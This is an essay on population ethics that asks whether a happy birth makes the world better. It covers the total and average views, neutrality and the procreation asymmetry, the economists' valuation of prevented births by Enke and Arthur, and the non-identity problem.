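# The Value of a Birth: Good in Itself or Dependent on Context

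## What the value of a birth means

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live, and who they are. One of its basic questions is whether the birth of someone who will have a good life makes the world better. Some philosophers think it does, because a good life is good and each additional one adds more good. Others think the new person's happiness adds nothing to the value of the world. Still others think the answer depends on the context, such as how many people already exist or what could have happened instead.

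Couples face the question when they think about a second or third child, and governments face it when they pay for contraception or childcare. It also arises, less obviously, in road safety. In *Should We Value Population?*, the philosopher John Broome (2005) points out that people saved by safer roads go on to have descendants, whose total wellbeing is generally much larger than that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety routinely ignore those descendants. Broome thinks only the assumption that the extra lives are in themselves neither good nor bad could justify this.

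Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different claims. The phrase "it depends on the circumstances" causes the most confusion, because people use it for four claims, two of which everyone in the dispute can accept.

### Ten people and an eleventh

A simple example is a world of ten people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 80. Lifetime wellbeing is Broome's term for how good a person's whole life is for that person. Zero is the point above which a life is good, or worth living, for the person who lives it. Broome leaves open what makes a life go well, whether pleasure, achievement or something else, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the answer. An eleventh person could come into existence with a lifetime wellbeing of 60. She would use resources that the others would otherwise have had, lowering their wellbeing by 3 each, or 30 in total.

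Without her, the sum of wellbeing is 10 × 80 = 800. With her, it is (10 × 77) + 60 = 830. The change is worth 60 − 30 = +30 if her own life counts, and −30 if only the loss to the others counts. So two people can agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether her birth is good.

The dispute is about the 60, since the 30 comes from the birth's effects on others. A birth's value in itself is the value it has because of the new person's own life, leaving out its effects on anyone else. Broome gives a good reason not to let worries about scarce resources settle the question of value in itself. If the demands that new people make on the earth outweighed the good in their lives, the same would on average be true of people already here, who also use resources every year they go on living. Yet most people want to prolong existing lives, so a shortage of resources cannot explain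 why they treat new lives so differently.

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of lifetime wellbeing, so the eleventh person's 60 counts in full and her birth is worth +30. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes the view as a simple product, the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing:

V = N × Q

A hundred people at 10 each and two hundred people at 5 each are therefore equally good, because both total 1,000. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the main theories, states that on this view having a happy child is good in itself, apart from any benefit to other people. The best-known objection is that, for any number of excellent lives, a large enough number of lives barely worth living would add up to more. Derek Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

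The total view also needs a zero point, as Greaves notes, and moving it can reverse the verdict in the example. Suppose a life is worth living only from the level previously marked as 40. The ten then have 40 each and the newcomer would have 20. The others still lose 30 in total, because moving the zero does not change the differences between levels. But the change is now worth 20 − 30 = −10, so her birth makes things worse. Shifting the zero can change which outcome has the larger sum only when the outcomes contain different numbers of people.

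### Good for her, and good

The figure of 60 measures how good the eleventh person's life is for her. Whether her life is good, and not just good for her, is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of a villain's health. Health is good for the villain, but one might think it bad that the villain is healthy. Neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life is in itself neither good nor bad. Someone who holds this view can accept that the eleventh person's life would be good for her, but denies that it would make the world better.

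Whether existing would be better for her than never existing is another question. Some philosophers think that comparison makes no sense, since in the world without her there is nobody to be worse off. The total view requires only a figure for how well her life would go, so it does not depend on the comparison.

That figure might seem to leave out the value of being alive. People sometimes speak as if being alive were good in addition to anything a life contains, in which case every birth would have this extra value. Thomas Nagel held a view of this kind. He thought that if we set aside everything in experience that makes life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On this view, a life with rather more bad than good in it could still be worth living.

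Andrew Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against this by asking how the bonus grows with the length of a life. If each year of being alive adds the same amount, then an endless life of neutral grey experience, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship, has infinite value and is better than an excellent life of nearly a quadrillion years. If every life instead gets the same bonus regardless of length, then a life of one minute of agony is worth living, provided its badness falls just short of the bonus. The bonus has to be large, because it was meant to outweigh the badness of a poor life lasting 73 years, roughly the current life expectancy. That badness would be some 38 million times as intense if it were packed into a single minute.

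The obvious compromise is a bonus that rises with length but levels off:

bonus = c × t / (t + n)

Here t is the length of the life in years, c is the ceiling on the bonus, and n is the number of years at which the bonus reaches half of c. A very large n brings back the problem of the endless grey life, and a very small n brings back the problem of the short agony. Lee works through n = 73. The bonus for a 73-year life is then c/2, so the worst such life still worth living has contents worth just above −c/2. A 73-year life whose contents are as good as those are bad has a total value slightly less than c, which makes it worse than the endless grey life, whose value is c. The bonus for a one-year life is c/74, so that life can be about twice as bad per year as the 73-year life and still count as worth living.

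How absurd this looks depends on how bad a life the defender wanted to rescue. Lee concedes that a tiny bonus has milder consequences, though it also makes the idea much less interesting. The dilemma does not apply to a version in which the bonus grows only with the amount of good in the life, so that empty lives and agonised lives get no bonus. Lee answers that the value then belongs to the good things, and that there is no reason to credit it to being alive. I think this matters little for births, since a bonus that depends on the good things in a life can simply be included in the 60.

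Lee's conclusion is about what makes a life good for the person living it, and it does not imply neutrality about births. Someone can agree that being alive has no value apart from what the life contains and still hold that adding a life with good contents improves the world.

### Better outcomes and what parents ought to do

The claims so far have been evaluative, meaning that they concern which outcome is better. Normative claims concern what someone ought to do. Broome distinguishes an evaluative and a normative sense of "neutral". Adding a person is neutral in the evaluative sense if a world with her is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. It is neutral in the normative sense if it is false both that you ought to add her and that you ought not to. Broome adopts the evaluative sense and leaves open how the two are connected, since philosophers disagree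 about it.

Even if the eleventh birth is worth +30, the parents are obliged to have the child only if people must always bring about the best available outcome, and many moral theories reject that requirement. Some let people give extra weight to their own lives, so a mother who would bear 20 of the 30 points of loss may decline to have the child, even though the world would be better if she did. Others forbid certain ways of producing good results, such as a government forcing her to have the child. Likewise, if the birth is worth −30, it does not follow that anyone may prevent it.

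According to Greaves, a weaker claim presumably does follow. If adding her makes the outcome better, there is at least some moral reason to add her, though other reasons may easily override it. Many people see no moral reason at all to have a child for the sake of the happiness the child would enjoy. They take this as evidence against the +30 itself, though it does not settle the question.

### Four things "it depends" can mean

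In the plainest sense, the value of a birth depends on context because births affect other people differently. If the eleventh person lowers the others' total welfare by 70 instead of 30, her birth has a value of 60 − 70 = −10 on the total view. If she becomes a gifted doctor who raises their total welfare by 20, the value is 60 + 20 = 80. Births on a crowded island and in an emptying village may differ in this way.

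People may also mean that the child's own life would go better or worse depending on the circumstances. Born in a famine, the eleventh person might have a wellbeing of 20 instead of 60, and if the loss to others is still 30, the total view again gives −10. Crowding can make life harder both for those already here and for the newcomer. People who think good lives are good in themselves have no reason to deny either effect. *Population Ethics* leaves open the empirical question of whether the actual world has reached the size at which another person lowers the total.

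A much more controversial claim is that the value of the same life depends on who else exists. On the total view, if the newcomer has a wellbeing of 60 and affects nobody else, she adds 60 whether the world contains ten people or ten billion. Greaves reports the contrary thought, that a life of a given quality seems more worth adding when only ten other people will ever live than when 100 billion will. The newcomer's value does depend on the others under the average view, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and under variable-value views, on which an extra good life adds less as the population grows.

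The principle at stake is separability: people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) contains a formal definition. Let X, Y and Z be populations, and let X + Z be the population made by putting X and Z together. A theory is separable if, for any three populations,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

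When comparing options, one can ignore whatever they share. The total view satisfies this principle, but the average view does not. Adding a life at welfare level 60 to ten people at 80 lowers the average from 80 to about 78, so on the average view it makes things worse. If there are also a hundred people at 20 on a distant planet, unaffected by anything that happens here, the same birth raises the average from about 25.5 to about 25.8. The average view then says that the birth makes things better, although the new person's welfare and everyone else's are the same as in the first case.

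Separability can still hold when the bar for births is higher. Someone might think that a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above 50, and count only the excess. The eleventh person then contributes 10, and her birth is worth 10 − 30 = −20. The bar is the neutral level, the single level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If it is 50 in every world, her contribution still depends only on her own life. Broome observes that it might instead vary with the size and wellbeing of the existing population, in which case separability fails.

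Finally, the same life may count differently depending on the alternatives. Suppose a couple can have either no child or a child whose welfare would be 60, with no effect on anyone else. Then suppose a harmless treatment before conception would raise the same child's welfare to 90. Everyone agrees that 90 is better than 60, so the treatment changes which choice is best. The controversial claim is that the treatment also changes how a life at 60 compares with no child, so that having the child at 60 is acceptable when nothing better is possible but worse than having no child once the treatment exists. On the total view, 90 is better than 60, and 60 is better than no child, whether or not the treatment is available.

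Contextualism about births is the view that a life's value varies with who else exists or what the alternatives are, even when its quality and its effects on others stay fixed. Neutrality, the view that good lives always add no value, is not a form of contextualism because it gives the same answer in every context.

### Parts and wholes

Contextualism can seem contradictory, because if a good life is good in itself, its value should not depend on other people it never affects. The same problem arises for value in general, and philosophers have debated it for more than a century.

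Moore, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, distinguished what is good as a means from what is good in itself. A means can have good effects in one place and bad effects in another, whereas a thing that is good in itself is good wherever it occurs. Moore's test was to imagine the thing existing alone and ask whether its existence would be good. Applied to a birth, the test compares a universe containing only one person, with a life at 60, to an empty universe. Someone who prefers the universe with the person in it thinks her life has value that doesn't depend on anyone else existing.

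Moore also gave a reason not to apply that result directly to a populated world. He held that a whole may have more or less value than the sum of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value when nobody is aware of it, and mere consciousness often has little, but the two together have great value, even though the value of each part is unchanged. A contextualist about births can likewise say that the eleventh person's life is worth 60 wherever she lives it, but that the population of eleven may be better than the population of ten by some other amount.

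In *Are there organic unities?*, Jonathan Dancy (2003) defends the rival idea that a part's own value changes with the whole it belongs to. In *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, Fletcher (2010) compares the two views using a man who takes pleasure in believing that a friend admires him. On Moore's account, the pleasure might always be worth +5. If the friend really admires him, and that admiration is also worth +5, the whole could be worth +20. If the friend secretly loathes him, and that loathing is worth −5, the whole could be worth −10. On Dancy's account, the pleasure itself can be worth +5 when the admiration is real and −5 when the friend loathes him.

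The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* notes that Moore's test is unreliable if Dancy is right, because something good in isolation may not be good when combined with other things. Brown sides with Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values*, arguing that Dancy's account multiplies values needlessly. Fletcher replies that Moore avoids this only by multiplying the things that have value, with a separate whole for every attitude the friend might take. That seems to me a fair answer to the complaint about simplicity, though it does not show that Dancy is right.

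A harder problem for Dancy's side is deciding which part has changed in value. Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde* ("Organic wholes and contextualism about final value"), imagines that Ada and Bo commit equally bad crimes. It is better that Bo be punished for his own crime than for Ada's. It is more natural to think that the punishment is less bad when it falls on the right person than that Bo's crime becomes less bad because he suffers for it, which is an odd thing to think. Carlson argues that attempts to make the parts add up to the value of the whole by letting their values vary often rest on choices that are arbitrary, or worse.

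Births raise the same problem. Suppose ten people exist and an eleventh is born with a welfare level of 60. Her birth affects nobody else, but it improves the world by only 40. Perhaps her life counts for less because the other ten exist, or perhaps each of their lives now counts for slightly less because she exists. The two populations compare the same way on either explanation, and a contextualist about births can compare them without dividing the 40 among the eleven people.

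## The 1960s to 1981: the price of a prevented birth

In the 1960s economists began to put a price on births, counting only the effects on other people. Death rates in poor countries had fallen quickly while birth rates stayed high, and many populations were on course to double within 25 to 35 years. In his *Address to the University of Notre Dame* (1969), Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, called this growth the greatest single obstacle to progress for most people in the underdeveloped world. He worried that every child needs food, housing and schooling but produces nothing for about 15 years, so a country with many children has less to invest. He denied that a smaller population had any value in itself.

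Stephen Enke, an economist at the research organisation RAND, had already quantified this worry in *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth* (1966), where he asked how much a typical infant costs existing people.

### Enke's method

The calculation starts with estimates of what the child will consume in each year of life and what the child will produce as an adult. It then discounts both to the year of birth and subtracts one from the other. Livingstone (1975), in *What Do Economists Really Know About Population*, a critical review written as Kenya prepared to expand family planning, sets this out as a formula. In simplified form it is:

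value of preventing a birth = sum over all years t of (consumption − output) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate. At 15%, $100 due in a year counts as $87 today, because $87 invested at 15% would grow to $100. The same $100 due in 30 years counts as only $1.50.

Enke took a country with an average income of $100 a year. At a discount rate of 15%, the child's consumption over the first 15 years came to $280. Between the ages of 15 and 55 the child would produce perhaps $840 more than he or she consumed, but at 15% this surplus was worth only $17 at birth. Preventing the birth was therefore worth $280 − $17 = $263, or about 2.6 times the average yearly income. Enke put the cost of preventing a birth at about $5.

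Enke also compared contraception with ordinary investment, in a country of 5 million people with a national output of $500 million. Suppose the government spends $5 million over ten years on factories that return 15% a year. Annual output ends up $0.75 million higher, a rise of 0.15%. If it spends the same money on contraception at $1 per woman per year, it reaches 500,000 women a year. They would otherwise have averaged 0.15 births each per year, so after ten years there are 750,000 fewer people, or 15% of the original population. He concluded that contraception was 100 times as effective at raising income per head.

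This comparison assumes that the missing children would have added nothing to output within the ten years, which is reasonable. It also assumes that half a million women would volunteer at $1 each. Livingstone cites a detailed estimate from Taichung, in Taiwan, of $25 to $30 per birth prevented, in unusually favourable conditions. Many women also stopped using the method they had been given, so a programme might only delay a birth that Enke counted as permanently prevented in his $263 figure.

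The hundredfold figure reached President Lyndon Johnson in April 1965, in a *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*. Komer suggested using foreign aid as an incentive for poor countries to make major efforts at birth control. Big Think quotes Johnson as later saying publicly that less than five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on economic growth. Komer himself wrote that things were already moving, so the memo did not start the policy. According to PAI's *The State of the Union Address That Kickstarted International Family Planning Programs*, the first population programme of USAID, the American aid agency, followed Johnson's address that January.

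Enke wanted governments to go further and pay people not to have children. He thought a country with an income of $100 a head could afford to give a woman $30 a year, about four months' consumption for an average person, for not becoming pregnant. She would receive it in payments of $10 at clinic visits every 17 weeks. Men who had a vasectomy could receive between $148 and $260, which Enke compared to a bonus approaching $10,000 in the United States. India's actual payments for sterilisation were small, and Livingstone thought they worked more as publicity than as serious inducements.

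### Why the discount rate matters so much

The discount rate alone can determine whether a birth counts as a gain or a loss to other people. Suppose a child consumes $50 a year until age 15, and then for 40 years produces $50 a year more than he or she consumes. Without discounting, the child costs others $750 and later gives them $2,000. At a discount rate of 15%, the cost is about $290 and the later surplus about $40, so the birth is worth −$250 to others. At 3%, the cost is about $600 and the surplus about $740, so the birth is worth +$140. The sign changes at just under 4%.

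Timing matters even more in Enke's own example. He valued the child's consumption at $384 at a discount rate of 10%, $280 at 15% and $212 at 20%. If consumption rises steadily through childhood, these figures imply an undiscounted total of roughly $850, almost the same as the later surplus of $840. Over a lifetime the child would take from others about as much as he or she gave back, and nearly all of the $263 arises because the child consumes before producing the surplus.

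The economist Julian Simon attacked this part of the method in a 1969 paper on the value of avoided births. As Livingstone reports, Simon pointed out that on Enke's reasoning, the way to maximise income per head over the next 15 years was probably to have no babies at all. A decade or so after that, the country would begin to run out of workers. He added that with a low discount rate Enke's argument "falls to the ground", because new babies could then have a positive value. This is slightly too strong for Enke's own figures, in which the child only about breaks even at a rate of zero, but it is right for any country where workers produce a larger surplus.

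Simon's own 1969 estimate of the value of an avoided birth in poor countries was also positive. He used a model by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover, whose 1958 study of India projected that falling fertility would make income per head 38% to 48% higher after 30 years. In their model, people save and invest part of what they no longer spend on children, and the returns compound. A lower discount rate gives more weight to those distant returns, so the value of preventing a birth is $222 at a 5% rate but $114 at 15%. A low rate therefore favours whatever pays off later, which may be the child's work or the savings from not having the child.

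Livingstone doubted that these savings would earn as much as Enke assumed. If poor countries had unlimited projects returning 15% a year, they would not stay poor for long. They may have a few very good projects, after which the next one returns perhaps 3%. A family with one fewer child may also eat better and save nothing, which is good for the family but produces no compound growth.

### Parents, ideas and the child

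Enke's original calculation also left out the parents' wish for a child. Livingstone recounts an example from the economist Harvey Leibenstein, in which a self-sufficient farming couple with two children have a third. Five people now share what four shared before, and nobody outside the family loses anything. If the parents prefer the child to the extra food, they are better off, yet Enke's method counts the child's consumption as a loss.

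This objection has much more force against paying people to use contraception than against offering it. When parents learn about contraception and freely choose to use it, their choice suggests that another child is worth less to them than it would cost them. Many parents wanted no more children, including 71% of those with three children in Thailand and 96% of those with five or more. But when a couple forgo a child they want in return for a bonus, the child's value to them has to be subtracted from the gain to everyone else. I think Enke's sums therefore make a reasonable case for offering contraception, but a poor one for paying people to use it. Enke later agreed that he should have included the value of children to their parents, though Livingstone found that Enke's later models still left it out.

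The sums also omitted any new ideas the child might have. Simon came to think this omission was serious, and in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that human ingenuity makes other resources plentiful. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that a growing population adds producers as well as consumers. The standard argument against population growth was that more people must share the same land and tools, so each has less to work with. This doesn't apply to ideas, because a billion people can use the same one without using it up.

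Suppose one child in a million grows up to have an idea worth $1 to each of a billion people. The average contribution per birth would be $1,000, well above Enke's $263. But if the idea comes 30 years after the birth, discounting at 15% reduces the $1,000 to $15, while discounting at 3% leaves about $410. These numbers are invented, and economists have since tried to estimate the real effect of population on growth. But the example shows that adding ideas to Enke's calculation would have changed little at the 15% rate he used.

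Simon came to doubt that any one number could summarise all this. In *The Welfare Effect of an Additional Child Cannot be Stated Simply* (1975), he argued that the effect could be positive or negative, depending on the economy the child is born into, the period considered and, most of all, the standard used to judge welfare.

Enke considered only the people already alive, so his standard excluded the child's wellbeing. Livingstone thought it inconsistent to count the welfare of existing people, whose births could also have been prevented, while ignoring the welfare of those whose births are prevented. The same calculation would have counted against the births of many people now alive.

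Because Enke excluded the child's welfare, the $280 is an estimate only of the loss to other people. Food that a child eats is lost to everyone else but does the child some good, so someone who counts the child's welfare will see the $280 largely as a transfer from other people to the child. In the earlier example of ten people and an eleventh, Enke's method would count the 30 that the others lose and leave out the 60 for the eleventh person's own life.

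That is a legitimate thing to estimate, and estimating it doesn't commit anyone to neutrality. A person could accept the $263 and still think the birth good overall, because the child's life is worth more than that. Someone assumes neutrality only if they treat the $263 as a complete answer to whether the birth would be good or bad.

### Road deaths and potential children

Broome complained that economists who value road safety ignore the descendants of the people saved. One exception was the economist Brian Arthur, in *The economics of risks to life* (1981). The article grew out of a 1979 report with the same title, which compared the social cost of different kinds of death in the United States. For a person who dies at a given age, Arthur's method gives:

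cost of the death = value of the lost years of life + value of the lost work + value of the lost children − consumption no longer needed

People who die on the roads tend to be younger than people who die of cancer. Arthur estimated that a road victim loses 34.3 years of life on average, and a cancer victim 15.5. He also estimated that every 100 road deaths prevent 32 births, compared with 2 for every 100 cancer deaths.

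The results depend on how much people value an extra year of life compared with the consumption needed to support it. If the two are equal, preventing a road death is worth $212,000 and preventing a cancer death $52,000, a ratio of about 4 to 1. If a year of life is worth two and a half times the consumption, the figures are $574,000 and $221,000, or about 2.6 to 1. The Economist reports the range as 2.5 to 4 times. Straight after the extra years of life, it mentions the potential children as another way in which road deaths cause a greater loss.

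Counting potential children reduces the loss assigned to a road death. A worked example in Arthur's 1978 draft values each additional child at −$68,125, and the 1979 results fit the same figure. The value is negative partly because a faster-growing population has to save more to equip its new workers. If a year of life is worth only the consumption that supports it, the value of the victim's lost years and the consumption saved cancel out. The loss from a road death is then 17 years of work at $13,749 a year, or about $234,000, minus about $22,000 for the 0.32 of a child the victim would have had on average. Without the children, the ratio of the loss from a road death to the loss from a cancer death would be about 4.4 instead of 4.1.

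Arthur also values the death of a newborn, at a loss of $371,000, using the same assumption about the value of a year of life. The method therefore values a child at −$68,000 before conception and +$371,000 just after birth. Almost all of the difference is the child's own enjoyment of life, which the method counts only once the child exists. Arthur warned in a note that the figure for a newborn does not measure whether another birth is desirable, because the analysis calculates what people already born would give up to avoid certain risks. That explains why the two figures differ, but it is not a reason to think that a good life adds value to the world only after it has begun.

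## From 1967: the claim that adding happy people is neutral

Economists who left the child's own wellbeing out of their calculations rarely gave a reason. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson gave one in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He was answering a common objection to utilitarianism, which in its simplest form is the view that people should bring about as much happiness as they can. Critics said utilitarians must therefore want couples to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery.

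### Narveson's argument

Narveson agreed that a birth can be good or bad for other people, and that these effects can be reasons for or against having a child. He denied that the child's own happiness is ever a reason to have the child. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People have a moral reason to do something only if it would change somebody's happiness.
2. If the birth of a happy child has no effect on others, everyone who already exists is exactly as happy as before.
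3. The child is not happier than before either, since the child did not exist before and has no other life to compare this one with.
4. So the child's happiness gives nobody a moral reason to have the child.

A birth can raise average happiness without making anyone who already exists happier. Suppose ten people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them could have a child with a happiness of 2. The average would rise from 1 to 12/11, or about 1.09. Narveson compares treating this as a rise in the general happiness to the reasoning of a king who promises the people of Fervia that they will soon be much happier, and then annexes a city of blissful Martians. Average happiness in Fervia rises, but none of the original Fervians is any happier.

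The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had described two universes, one with a million happy beings and the other with two million equally happy ones. Smart preferred the larger one but did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. Narveson thought preferences about population size were a matter of taste. For the same reason, he thought a universe with people in it was morally no better than an empty one. He pointed out that people have a duty to keep their promises, but nobody infers that they must make as many as possible.

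The comparison with promises fits only if happiness matters in the same way as kept promises. Keeping a promise matters because someone made it, and we don't need more promises. Smart's preference suggests that happiness is different. The story of Fervia doesn't settle the matter either, since the Fervians wanted to know whether they themselves would gain. The argument rests on the premise that a moral reason requires a change in somebody's happiness, and anyone who thinks that a good life makes the world better will reject that premise.

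By 1973 Narveson had condensed the view into a slogan: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He also wrote, as The Economist reports, that there is nothing "even slightly unbenevolent" about not having children one could have had. Broome and Morton (1994), in *The Value of a Person*, describe a couple who could have a happy child but would be slightly better off without one, and so decide against it. Most people think the couple had no reason to have the child, rather than a reason outweighed by the small loss to themselves.

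### The procreation asymmetry

Narveson did not extend this indifference to unhappy children. He thought that if a couple can foresee that their child would have a painful disease all its life, they have a duty not to have the child. He admitted that this looked peculiar after the rest of his argument, but explained that the duty to relieve suffering has the form "if anyone is suffering, relieve it". A couple with no child cannot break this duty, since there is no child whose suffering they have failed to relieve, but a couple who knowingly have a miserable child do break it, because that child now exists and they could have prevented its misery.

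The result depends on which duties we have, as well as on their form. A duty to make everyone as happy as possible has the same form, but a couple would break it by having any child who would be less than perfectly happy. Narveson saw this and concluded that there is no such duty.

In *Problems of Population Theory*, a long review of a collection of essays on future generations, McMahan (1981) named this combination "the Asymmetry". McMahan defined it as the view that the fact that a life would be worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason not to create it, while the fact that a life would be worth living is no reason to create it, or only a relatively weak one. McMahan thought the Asymmetry matched common sense.

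An explanation of why a child's happiness is no reason to have it tends to undermine the claim that a child's misery is a reason not to, and vice versa. If coming into existence cannot make anyone better or worse off, as Narveson argued, then a happy child gains nothing by being born, but a miserable child loses nothing either, so its misery is no reason against having it. If coming into existence can harm a miserable child, then it can presumably benefit a happy one, and that benefit would normally be a reason to have the child.

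McMahan suspected that Narveson was really relying on the idea that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone with a complaint. A miserable child can complain of having been born, but a happy child who never exists cannot complain of anything. This idea accounts for both halves of the asymmetry, but only if Narveson drops the claim that existence cannot harm anyone. Another objection, from the philosopher Timothy Sprigge, is that if the miserable child's complaint counts, the happy child's gratitude should count too.

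Jonathan Bennett, a contributor to the collection, instead proposed that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the wellbeing of the people who would exist if nobody performed it. A child's future happiness therefore can't oblige a couple to have it, because the child wouldn't exist if they didn't. A child's future misery can oblige them to avoid having it, because the child would exist if they failed to do so. Bennett thought it made no sense to regret the absence of happiness that would belong to nobody. McMahan replied that it ought to make just as little sense to be glad when a couple avoid having a miserable child, since the absent misery would also belong to nobody.

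The asymmetry also has an awkward consequence for ordinary births, since any child might have a terrible life. Suppose that out of 1,000 children, 999 will have a lifetime wellbeing of 60 and one will have −60. If good lives count for nothing, the thousand births together have a value in themselves of −60. Nils Holtug objected that this would imply the last people on earth should let humanity die out, even if nearly all their descendants would flourish. McMahan's allowance for a "relatively weak" reason to create happy people could avoid this result. If good lives count for a tenth of their value, the 999 contribute almost +6,000, far outweighing the one bad life. But accepting even a weak reason to create happy people means giving up strict neutrality. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, rejects neutrality completely, holding that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives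 as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

### Whether existing can be better than never existing

The idea that nobody gains by being born long predates Narveson. The Roman poet Lucretius asked what we would have lost if we had never been born. But this idea alone does not establish neutrality. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer imagines Lucy, who never exists but would have had 80 years of good life. To conclude that the world is no worse without Lucy, we need to assume both that never existing is not worse for her and that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit and Broome accept the first assumption but reject the second, so they can hold that the world is worse without her.

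Narveson later moved in this direction. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he still maintains that creating people does not benefit them, because there is nobody to receive the benefit. But he now answers "of course!" to the question of whether a child's future happiness is a good reason to have it. He denies that this reason amounts to a duty, and thinks that couples may have children or not as they please, provided they don't impose serious burdens on others. However, when he explains why good lives should matter to us, he mentions that parents and benevolent people like there to be happy people, and that additional people usually benefit everyone else. Those are effects on others, so it is unclear how far he has abandoned neutrality.

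The main argument against saying that existence is better for Lucy is that never existing would then have been worse for her, even though there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler answer by giving Lucy a wellbeing of zero in the world without her. Critics object that someone who does not exist has no level of wellbeing, not even zero.

In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012) defend the comparison in another way. They argue that if Lucy exists, existing can be better for her than never existing. It does not follow that things would have been worse for her if she had never existed, because there would then have been no Lucy for them to be worse for. They rely on a fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which, roughly, one thing is better for Lucy than another if someone who cares about her ought to prefer it for her sake.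 A friend can be glad for Lucy's sake that she exists. In *On the value of coming into existence*, Holtug (2001) goes further and argues that, in one important sense, not coming into existence can harm a person.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's position removes the apparent absurdity, but it does not show that anyone has a reason to create Lucy. Her parents' having her is better for her, although their not having her would not be worse for anyone. A person who thinks that every wrong needs a victim can accept this and keep the procreation asymmetry.

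Pummer argues that never existing, like dying, can be worse for a person, using cases on the border between the two. Suppose that being a person requires enough of some property, such as a mental capacity, that varies by very fine degrees. In one case, a being just reaches the threshold, exists as Lucy for a second and dies, losing 80 years of good life. In the other, the being perishes just short of the threshold, so Lucy never exists. The cases are almost identical, but if never existing cannot be worse for anyone, Lucy suffers an enormous loss in the first and none in the second. The gap is even larger if she would have lived for 1,080 years. Pummer finds it implausible that such a slight difference in the facts could make such a large difference in value.

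This assumes that a death after one second is a great loss to Lucy. Someone who thinks death matters much less to a being with hardly any mental life can instead treat the two cases alike by saying that she loses little in either.

Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit took the middle position that existing can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. Nagel wrote that we are all fortunate to have been born, but that it would not have been a misfortune never to have been. McMahan explains that this could be so because "better for" compares two conditions of the same person, while "good for" need not compare anything. A life at 60 is good for the person living it, whatever we say about a world in which that person never exists.

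L. W. Sumner and McMahan disagreed about how much good conception does. Sumner thought it accounts for only a small share of the good in a happy life, since parents' care and much else are also necessary. He compared it to one vote for a candidate who needs 100 votes and gets exactly 100, where each vote contributes a hundredth of the result. McMahan answered that without that vote the candidate would lose, and nobody can be 99% elected. Likewise, he argued, without conception there would be no life at all, so it does the person as much good as the whole life contains.

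If existence can be good for people, creating someone with a wellbeing of 60 does that person 60 units of good. If all such goods count, ranking outcomes by how much good they do people gives the same results as the total view, as McMahan points out, following Parfit. Narveson's concern for people, rather than for quantities of happiness, would then no longer support neutrality. Defenders of neutrality have to deny either that existence is good for people or that this kind of good is a reason to create them.

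In the essay *Mistakes with Nonexistent People*, Katja Grace says that many everyday arguments for ignoring possible people rest on simpler errors. One such argument is that people who don't exist have no preferences and cannot mind missing out. Grace replies that value lies in comparing options. Calling someone worse off for not existing means that they have more wellbeing in the options where they exist, not that they suffer in the others. Another argument is that nobody can know anything about a person who doesn't exist. Grace answers that an unbaked cake has no flavour, but we can still say it would more likely have been chocolate than fish. Similarly, we can predict that a child would probably enjoy music and food and be glad to be alive.

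Grace does not claim to have shown that possible people matter. The cake example deals well with the worry about knowledge, but Narveson could accept every prediction about the child's life. He objected that comparing the child's wellbeing across the two options requires a figure for each, and there is none for the option without the child. The two sides disagree about whether to treat that missing figure as zero.

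### The mother who can wait

Neutrality faces a separate difficulty when a choice affects which child will exist. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines a woman with a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but suffer from headaches. If she waits, her child will not have headaches. Waiting seems clearly better. But the later child will grow from a different egg and sperm and be a different person, so waiting prevents the earlier child from existing rather than sparing that child headaches.

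The non-identity problem arises when a mother can have a child now or wait and have a different child later. Suppose the earlier child would have a wellbeing of 60 and the later child 90. A treatment that raised the same child from 60 to 90 would give that child a gain of 30, which Narveson could count, but waiting gives nobody that gain. The child born at 60 has a good life and cannot complain that the mother should have waited, because that child would then never have existed. Neutrality implies only that adding either child is neither good nor bad, which gives the mother no reason to prefer one to the other.

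The same problem arises for public policy. McMahan explained that any large policy changes when people conceive, and that after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. If the policy leaves people two centuries from now with poorer but still good lives, it has made none of them worse off. Thomas Schwartz, another contributor to the collection, inferred that we have no obligation to avoid such policies. McMahan preferred to reject the principle behind this conclusion.

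Narveson tried to remain neutral about whether to have a child, but added that anyone choosing between possible children should have the happier one, other things being equal. This rule gives the right answer for the mother, but McMahan could find no basis for it in Narveson's theory, since a mother who breaks it makes nobody worse off. The rule is also hard to apply to groups. Suppose one policy would lead to 3 million extra people with a happiness level of 60 each, and another to 2 million different people with a level of 80 each. The larger group has more total happiness, 180 million against 160 million, but the smaller group has a higher average, and the rule does not settle which group counts as happier.

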